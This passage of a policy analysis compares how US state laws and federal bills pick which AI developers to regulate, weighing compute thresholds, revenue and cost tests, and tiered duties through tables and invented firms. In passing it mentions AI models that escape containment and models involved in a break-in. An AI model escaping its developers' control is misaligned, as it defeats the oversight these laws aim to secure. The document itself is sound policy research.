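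The federal government has since chosen a weaker approach. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expands voluntary oversight "while stopping short of formal licensing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But a president can replace an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, so developers who want lasting protection from licensing need that limit in a statute.

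### What a notice cannot do

A notice requirement does not block a model's release. Under the BIS proposal, a developer could have reported that its model gave testers working instructions for a biological weapon, answered every question on time and released the model the next day, unless some other law prevented it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to collect information before deciding what else to require, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that is ready for release now.

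A notice is also useless if nobody reads it. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would send BIS only 60 notices a year, so a small team with enough technical knowledge to understand them could read them all.

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, though the lab was unsure whether Sol needed its own. Outsiders could find these gaps because the summaries are public. Keeping compute notices confidential protects developers, but it also means that only officials can check them.

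Officials also need a way to find companies that don't file. Biden's order required companies to report large computing clusters, which would have helped. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 fall far below that threshold but could complete the same run in about six months. Chaudhry proposed a registry to track large collections of chips and a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could contact the government. Either could alert officials to an unreported training run.

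## Why do US states combine compute with a cost or revenue test?

New York's list of large developers will be short because it includes only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on the same companies. A regulator can learn almost nothing about what a model can do from its developer's revenue, so the revenue test needs a different justification from the compute test. Lawmakers added the revenue test mainly to protect small companies, and raised the threshold to address opponents' objections.

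### How the tests changed

The final text of California's SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model also came under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Every covered developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and test it before release. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

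After the governor vetoed that bill, its successor, SB 53, at first relied on compute alone. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and people can adapt it to many tasks, so a weather model doesn't count.) The committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

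By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this increase among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments also excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the committee's July revenue test, a start-up with a huge model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, but the September version gave such companies a lighter set of duties. People relying on companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million lost the most protection, because those companies moved from the full duties to the lighter ones.

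New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of "frontier model" much like SB 1047's. In the New York State Senate's text, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or one that a developer distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. To be covered, a company also had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

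Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. A March 2026 amendment replaced New York's tests with California's. Illinois then used the same numbers in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

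| Law and tier | Tests | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for over $10 million | Security, shutdown ability and safety protocol before training; tests before release; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit from 2026 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE, as first passed | Frontier model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from one for over $5 million; and over $100 million spent on frontier models in total | Publish a safety protocol; assess and reduce risks; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 |
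| SB 53, frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Short report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments; report to the state on risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| Amended RAISE, frontier developer | As in SB 53 | Short report; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
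| Amended RAISE, large frontier developer | As in SB 53 | Also the framework and risk summaries; file a disclosure statement and share the office's costs | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, frontier developer | Almost as in SB 53 | Short report; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, large frontier developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee; later, the framework and a yearly independent audit | Filing 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

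The short report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Only a large frontier developer has to add what it found about catastrophic risks.

The revenue test also affects enforcement. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published its report would break the law, but neither statute sets a fine for that.

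### "And" removes developers, "or" adds them

Revenue makes sense only as a condition added to a compute threshold. If a law covered any company that met either test, it would cover every large supermarket chain, including those that had never trained a model. When a law requires both, a company is exempt if it falls below either threshold. Making a condition sufficient on its own suits cases where the condition is itself a sign of danger, such as the European Commission's designation of a model below the EU's compute threshold.

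Older American texts joined their tests with both "and" and "or", which could produce odd results. Under the first version of RAISE, a company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model had made a frontier model itself. But it had no duties unless it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, which would have taken 17 models at that price. The company spending test therefore left the law's separate rule for cheap distilled models with little effect.

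*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that lawmakers added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million. If so, the clause might well have failed to cover DeepSeek. CSIS also thinks lawmakers dropped the clause because they realised that other techniques could produce small, powerful models. A simpler explanation is that they copied California's definitions, which had no such clause.

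Like a second stage of screening, an extra condition can't increase the number of dangerous models a law covers. But a revenue test removes models without regard to danger, whereas most of the models an evaluation removes are harmless. In the invented group of 200 models, the compute threshold flagged 40, of which 8 were dangerous. Suppose companies below the revenue line made a quarter of the dangerous models and a quarter of the harmless ones. The heavier duties would then cover 30 models, 6 of them dangerous. Dangerous models would still make up 20% of those covered, compared with 69% after the evaluation.

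The share would rise if large companies' models were more dangerous than small companies' models. They may be in one respect, because a company with high revenue probably has more users, so a failure would affect more people. But for the risks these state laws are mostly about, such as help with making a biological weapon, one malicious user is enough to cause the harm.

### What a cost test measures

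A cost test follows spending, which has some connection with how serious a training project is. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, SB 1047's $100 million would have bought:

10^26 × (100 / 70) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

A developer could therefore have exceeded the bill's compute threshold by about 40% without being covered by the bill. If the price of computing had halved, the developer could have used 2.9 × 10^26 operations and still not been covered. The bill also raised the dollar amount every year with inflation. In effect, the cost test was a compute threshold that would have risen as computing got cheaper.

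This helps start-ups, because they don't take on new duties when a large training run becomes affordable. But it's bad for safety, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is just as dangerous if its developer paid less for the chips. The cost test also limited the effect of lowering the compute threshold. If California had lowered it to 10^25 operations, the bill still would not have covered a run of that size, because such a run would have cost only about $7 million.

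Spending is also hard to measure because a company that owns its chips pays for hardware, electricity and buildings over several years, while a company that rents them pays a bill for the training run. SB 1047 dealt with this by pricing every developer's compute at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. Each developer assessed its own cost, and the assessment had to be reasonable.

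That still left room for choice, because the price of renting a chip depends on the chip, the length of the contract and the provider. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would cost $91 million, and its developer would have no duties. If the price were 10% higher, the run would cost just over $100 million and all the duties would apply. Two honest accountants could easily disagree by that much, and the developer has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

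*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers, and favors compute among measures of this kind. It also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law applies, citing an earlier AI policy in New York where this led to "widespread null compliance". Checking a developer's cost estimate would also take more work than checking the number of operations alone, because an official would have to verify the price too.

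### What a revenue test measures

Revenue is much easier to check, because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. But it doesn't include investment, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and has $40 million in sales counts as small, even though it could pay for security, tests and lawyers far more easily than many companies above the revenue threshold.

The laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A large company therefore can't escape the heavier tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that releases its first product in March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December stays in the lighter tier until January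 2028.

The case for a revenue test depends on how much the legal duties would cost a small company. Duties costing $10 million would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales, but only 2% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. However, a start-up that trains a model with 10^26 operations has already spent about $70 million on computing, and investors who funded that could probably provide another $10 million for safety.

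The revenue test will matter more if computing gets much cheaper. If the same run cost $7 million, duties costing $10 million would more than double the project's cost, and a university laboratory or a small company might abandon it. New York separately protects academic research by exempting accredited colleges and universities in the state.

So far, the revenue test may have exempted nobody from the heavier tier. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, tracked three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS expected both companies to have revenue in the billions. Epoch's list relies on outside estimates and may omit developers that keep their compute secret.

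The number of models above the compute threshold is likely to grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of their developers will probably have revenue below $500 million. The firm adds that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a small foreign company could have duties too.

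### Three invented firms

Three invented firms show how much the choice of tests matters. The costs use the same 2024 price.

The first is a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue. Its training methods are very efficient, and its model matches the best in the world after training with 6 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $42 million. It did not use distillation. The second is a start-up with $20 million in revenue that spent $140 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The third is a firm with $8 billion in revenue that fine-tuned another company's published model. The original training used 3 × 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuning used another 4 × 10^25 and cost $28 million.

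| Firm | SB 1047 | RAISE, as first passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory, efficient model | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up, huge model | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter tier | Lighter tier |
| Large firm, adapted model | Full duties | No duties | No duties | Unclear |

The rich laboratory is below 10^26 operations, so none of the laws covers it, whatever other conditions it meets. If its next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, it will fall into the lighter tier in the three states. That training run would cost $84 million, so SB 1047 would still not have covered it. The laboratory will have to publish a safety framework only when its revenue passes $500 million.

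The start-up has spent more than three times as much on computing as the rich laboratory. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE classified it as a major developer because of that spending. The current laws classify it by its sales and require the short report instead. If its model turned out to be the most dangerous in the world, the start-up would have to report any critical safety incident but would not have to publish a plan for preventing one.

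The large firm has the most money of the three and a powerful model, but it didn't do most of the training. SB 1047 had a rule for this case, which would have covered the firm at 4 × 10^25 operations but not at 10^25, which would cost about $7 million. The original developer still had duties concerning some altered copies of its model. But the bill's definition of these copies, read literally, included fine-tuned ones only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

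Under SB 53, the adapted model probably counts as a frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which totals 3.4 × 10^26 operations here. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. The large firm has used 4 × 10^25, so it has no duties. The amended RAISE Act has the same wording.

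Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. Those specifications include the original training run. A regulator could argue that the large firm should add the other company's 3 × 10^26 operations to its own. That would make it a large frontier developer, which needs a framework and a yearly audit. The firm would reply that Illinois meant to copy California. That is probably the better reading, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the other two. But a court may have to decide, because the Illinois definition is missing a few words.

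### Duties without an examination or an off-ramp

In these states, the heavier tier of duties applies only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a cost or revenue test. The lighter tier depends almost entirely on compute, since training any foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is enough. In both tiers, the duties start without anyone examining the model, and a developer can't end them by proving that its model is harmless. A company can move from the heavier tier to the lighter one if its revenue falls, regardless of its model's risk.

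The lack of an off-ramp matters less because the duties are mainly about transparency. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer, not the state, decides what counts as dangerous and which safeguards to use. But it must follow its published framework, and in New York and Illinois it can face a penalty if it doesn't.

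The state laws have a little of the two-stage structure that Heim and Koessler want. Compute and revenue determine who must assess models, and the developer's framework must link safeguards to the results of those assessments. But the developer sets the standard its models must meet and judges its own tests, so a company that counts only very extreme abilities as dangerous can comply fully while adding few safeguards. The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

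Under SB 1047, the compute and cost tests determined which developers were covered, and a model's assessment results could then bar its release. The later laws have no such rule. They cover some smaller companies that SB 1047 did not, such as a developer that spends $84 million on a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but they require much less.

New York and Illinois make one duty a condition of doing business. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the costs. The statement lists names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and neither law requires a developer to meet a safety standard to file it. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

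### Regulating companies instead of models

A revenue test already measures the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose going further and making the company the main object of regulation. The law would target the largest AI developers, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than models identified by their training compute.

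Regulating the company as well as the model makes sense because many important precautions are company-wide decisions, such as who can copy model parameters, how staff report a danger, and how much freedom AI systems have inside the company's own network. These precautions are still needed when a particular model falls below 10^26 operations. A company also has many models, uses some of them only internally, and can combine them. A law about the company still applies if single large training runs come to matter less, and the company can determine its status once a year instead of for every model.

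The July 2025 version of SB 53 came close to this design. One model above 10^26 operations was enough to make a company a large developer, and its duties also covered its other foundation models. A company could leave some models out of its safety protocol if it explained that they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law lacks this modest exemption. The September amendments limited the duties to models above the threshold.

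That amendment may matter more than the higher revenue threshold. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, then learned to build better models with 6 × 10^25. Under July's version, it would have had to publish a report for each new model. Under the final law, it doesn't have to publish anything about them, even though they are more capable than the model that made it a large frontier developer. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models below 10^26 operations suggests that the problem is not just theoretical. July's version would also have covered the models in the Hugging Face break-in, regardless of their compute, if OpenAI had trained another model above the compute threshold.

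*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against the usual measures of company size, which ignore how the AI industry works. Small companies can build powerful models, and the report gives DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as number of employees. A test of overall size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. However, the report accepts that an exemption based on revenue or number of employees can be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups.

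Spending on AI research is a better test than general measures of company size, such as revenue, because it excludes most supermarkets and includes a rich laboratory with no sales. But it would miss a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as AI research, such as whether to include the $1 billion a year that a carmaker might spend on self-driving software. A company-wide duty can also cover many harmless models. A large developer's small translation tool doesn't need a report on biological weapons merely because the company also makes a frontier model.

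These objections apply less to a law that combines the two approaches, for example by first using spending to identify companies and then using tests to decide which of their models need safeguards. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which CSIS describes as far from final approval, uses spending for the first step. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the previous 12 months. The bill would cover the rich laboratory with its $42 million model if the laboratory spent another $60 million on other models in the same year. No version of the California, New York or Illinois tests would cover it. CSIS expects that lawmakers could drop this coverage of cheaper models, as New York did.

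In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the question of which companies to cover as one California still has to settle as it puts SB 53 into practice. They expect such early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Ball was on the report's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI, which has a direct interest in where the line falls. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and a narrow scope would limit that evidence. If the state hears only from companies with large models and high revenue, it will learn little about rich laboratories with efficient models, and will have less basis for deciding whether to include them. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's 2025 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to require another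 law.

The American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 comparison of the three states supports mandated transparency partly because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This argument works best for companies that have already made such commitments, as the largest developers have. A new laboratory with billions from investors may have made none, and none of the three laws requires it to write any if its revenue is below $500 million.

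## How does the use of a threshold change the dispute over its level?

The argument over which AI developers to regulate reached the US Congress in 2026. Much of the disagreement is about what a company would have to do after crossing a compute threshold, but the level of the threshold is also disputed. A bipartisan bill sets it at 10^26 operations, and a draft that Anthropic circulated sets it at 10^25. David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, says the lower figure would hurt start-ups, while Anthropic says the higher one misses powerful models.

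### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 with four other representatives on 23 July, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its three tiers share this compute threshold but differ by developer size. Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

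| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, including any risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
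| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require an outsider to judge whether safeguards are good enough. The bill imposes this costly duty only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so a start-up that crossed the 10^26 threshold but had spent less would not have to pay for it.

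The bill's strongest power, which applies to all three tiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The compute line is just a filter here, because crossing it exposes a developer to the power but doesn't trigger an order. Lowering the line to 10^25 for this power alone would put very little burden on the developers of harmless models. Keeping it at 10^26 leaves models trained with less compute beyond the reach of an order, however dangerous they are.

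Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute line and the dollar amounts but not lower them. The official would have to aim for thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, meeting that aim would require a lower line, which only Congress could set. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

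The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and same-day referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Like the Senate's evaluation bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

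### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The company's name does not appear in the document, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's. He said it put the company's June policy proposals into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

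*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a revenue test of $500 million and two tiers of developers. The biggest laboratories would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to grade their models every 180 days. The draft is unfinished, with an empty findings section, three possible titles and some penalties still blank.

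A reader who looked only at the compute lines would expect Anthropic's draft to be the stricter bill, since its line is ten times lower. But many advocates of AI safety regulation attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two bills mainly by their duties and powers:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
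| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides much of them | Overrides much of them |

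Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The lower compute threshold thus exposes more models to suspension, but the court procedure makes each suspension harder to obtain.

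Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If so, the draft's evaluations would be cheaper for developers but reveal less. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

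Anthropic has defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse, but accepts that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody uses the power. The procedure is more cautious than the company's June proposals might suggest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

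After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino wants it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the draft's risk thresholds, which are based on harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) rather than compute. On 4 December, McCandlish was still recommending a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

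### What Sacks objects to

David Sacks objected to the compute threshold the day after the draft leaked. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 operations is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 he associates with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold could give well-funded laboratories an advantage, because they could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

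A higher threshold might not satisfy Sacks. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of official approval. Under product liability, a company pays for harm that its product causes. This needs no compute threshold, since a court can look at the harm whether the model took 10^23 operations or 10^27. Neither bill would make developers get each model approved before release, but both go well beyond liability.

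Anthropic answers that a threshold of 10^26 misses powerful models, including some of its own, and that lowering it to 10^25 may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This doesn't contradict Sacks's main complaint, because a threshold of 10^26 can leave out dangerous models while one of 10^25 covers many harmless ones.

The two sides do disagree about how far 10^25 is below the frontier. Sacks's figure of 10^27 may be right for some companies' largest models, but McCandlish says that Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations have advanced the frontier. For those models, the gap is less than tenfold. Sacks made his comparison four days before McCandlish's disclosure. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without training totals for individual models.

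The claim about most of Silicon Valley looks exaggerated for the next few years. The forecast mentioned earlier has 165 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. The lower threshold would roughly double the number of models covered but still involve a small part of the technology industry.

Sacks has a better case if the law also covers companies that adapt other people's models. Anthropic's draft counts the original training run towards a modified model's total compute, and defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model. A court might decide that a start-up has done so when it fine-tunes a published model that is already above the line, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The FRONTIER Act has similarly unclear wording, but few published models are close to its line of 10^26. Lawmakers could fix this without moving the line by counting only the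 compute a company uses itself.

Anthropic's claim about its own burden is plausible, but it concerns the change from one threshold to the other. If a competitor trains all its important models above 10^26, a lower threshold adds nothing to its duties, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models could come under the law for the first time. After the change, both companies would have the same duties. A larger bill for Anthropic also doesn't disprove Sacks's point about competition. A company with $20 billion in revenue could pay for ten $2 million audits with 0.1% of that revenue, while one audit might delay a small rival's next product.

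### Does the size test protect start-ups?

In August, before the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the charge that the company wants rules that hurt smaller competitors. He said that Anthropic tries to do the opposite, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026).

The $500 million revenue test in the draft answers much of Sacks's objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and stay out of the heavier tier. It might still have some lighter duties, and it would lose the protection once its revenue passed $500 million, but by then it would no longer be a start-up.

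The revenue test works less well for ordinary technology companies. Many software firms have more than $500 million in revenue but are far from the frontier of AI. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which such a firm can easily afford, and the price falls as chips improve. A low threshold could "eventually" bring these firms, more than start-ups, into the heavier tier.

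The FRONTIER Act's AI-spending test would exclude most of them. The table applies three combinations of compute threshold and size test to hypothetical companies, none of which has another model above 10^26 operations. The rich laboratory from the comparison of state laws is assumed to have earned $40 million a year for three years and spent $2 billion on AI in that time.

| Company and its largest model | 10^26, with FRONTIER's size tests | 10^25, with a $500 million revenue test | 10^25, with FRONTIER's size tests |
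|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue; 3 × 10^25 | No duties | Lighter tier | Lowest tier |
| Software firm with $600 million in revenue and $50 million of AI spending; 2 × 10^25 | No duties | Heavier tier | Lowest tier |
| Rich laboratory; 6 × 10^25 | No duties | Lighter tier | Large developer |
| AI company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion of AI spending; 8 × 10^25 | No duties | Heavier tier | Very large developer |

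The combination in the last column is in neither bill, but it deals with both sides' complaints better than either bill does. It covers the efficient models that worry Anthropic and puts the expensive duties on companies that spend heavily on AI. The start-up and the software firm would have to publish a short report with each new model. Sacks might still object, but the dispute would then be about the cost of that report.

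### Thirty more models

The table compares two duties that could follow if lowering the threshold brought in 30 more models. The first row assumes that each developer files a notice costing $20,000, and the second that each pays for a $2 million audit. The last column keeps the earlier assumption that catching a dangerous model avoids a loss of $90 million, and shows how often the duty has to prevent such a loss to pay for itself.

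| Duty | Cost for 30 models | Share of a $7 million training run | Share of a $70 million training run | Must prevent a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | $0.6 million | 0.3% | 0.03% | Once in 4,500 notices |
| Audit | $60 million | 29% | 2.9% | Once in 45 audits |

If crossing the threshold requires a notice, it is reasonable to set it at 10^25, because even a slight chance of learning something important justifies spending $0.6 million. If crossing it triggers an audit, it is just as reasonable to set it at 10^26, because an audit would add almost a third to the cost of a run at 10^25 but only about 3% at 10^26. People who assume different uses could therefore disagree about the number while agreeing on every fact about the models.

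A higher threshold therefore suits heavier duties, which fits the earlier finding that a filter should sit lower than a threshold that settles a model's status by itself. But even a costly audit can be worth requiring, depending on how many of the added models are dangerous. If one in ten were dangerous and audits reliably caught them, 30 audits would cost $60 million and avoid $270 million in losses. If only one in 100 were dangerous, the same audits would avoid $27 million.

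Lawmakers who use tiers can set different thresholds for different requirements. If all 30 developers file a notice and the six largest also pay for an audit, the total cost is $12.6 million. In its comments on the draft of California's policy report, LawAI recommended that lawmakers combine compute thresholds with tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions.

The tiers can depend on compute or on the size of the company, and each choice misses different models. If a law requires notices from 10^25 FLOP and audits from 10^26, a large company's efficient model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs no audit, which is the problem Anthropic describes. If only companies that spend heavily need audits, a small company's powerful model is not audited. A law could require audits both for all models above 10^26 FLOP and for models above 10^25 from companies that spend heavily, but a start-up that trained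 a very large model would then have to pay for an audit.

Tiers also make it easier to start with a low threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which is risky at 10^26 because only Congress could fix a threshold that was set too high. If the bill started at 10^25 with light duties, officials could later raise the threshold to drop models that turned out not to matter. Including those models until then would cost $20,000 per notice, at the price assumed above.

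## What must a regulator be able to do if compute only flags models?

The case for a low threshold with light duties depends on somebody examining the flagged models. A regulator therefore needs legal power to demand documents and test the models, ideally without the filters customers encounter, which can hide what a model can do. It needs staff who can run an evaluation, or at least recognise a bad one. It needs a standard that links results to duties, so that developers know what each finding will lead to. It also needs a deadline for its decision and a default that applies if it misses the deadline.

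The default sounds like a detail, but when a regulator is short of staff it settles most cases.

### When the deadline passes

In the invented group of 200 models, the compute threshold flagged 40, of which 8 were dangerous. Suppose the regulator finishes evaluating only some of the 40 in time and picks them at random. The law could either free the unevaluated models from the heavier duties or keep those duties in place. The table uses the earlier costs: $90 million for each dangerous model missed, $10 million for each harmless model regulated and $1 million for each evaluation.

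| Evaluations finished | Silence means release | Silence means the duties stay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 dangerous and 3.2 harmless models regulated; total cost $324 million | The same |
| 25 | 4.5 dangerous, 2 harmless; $540 million | 7.5 dangerous, 14 harmless; $390 million |
| 5 | 0.9 dangerous, 0.4 harmless; $828 million | 7.9 dangerous, 28.4 harmless; $478 million |
| None | None; $900 million | 8 dangerous, 32 harmless; $500 million |

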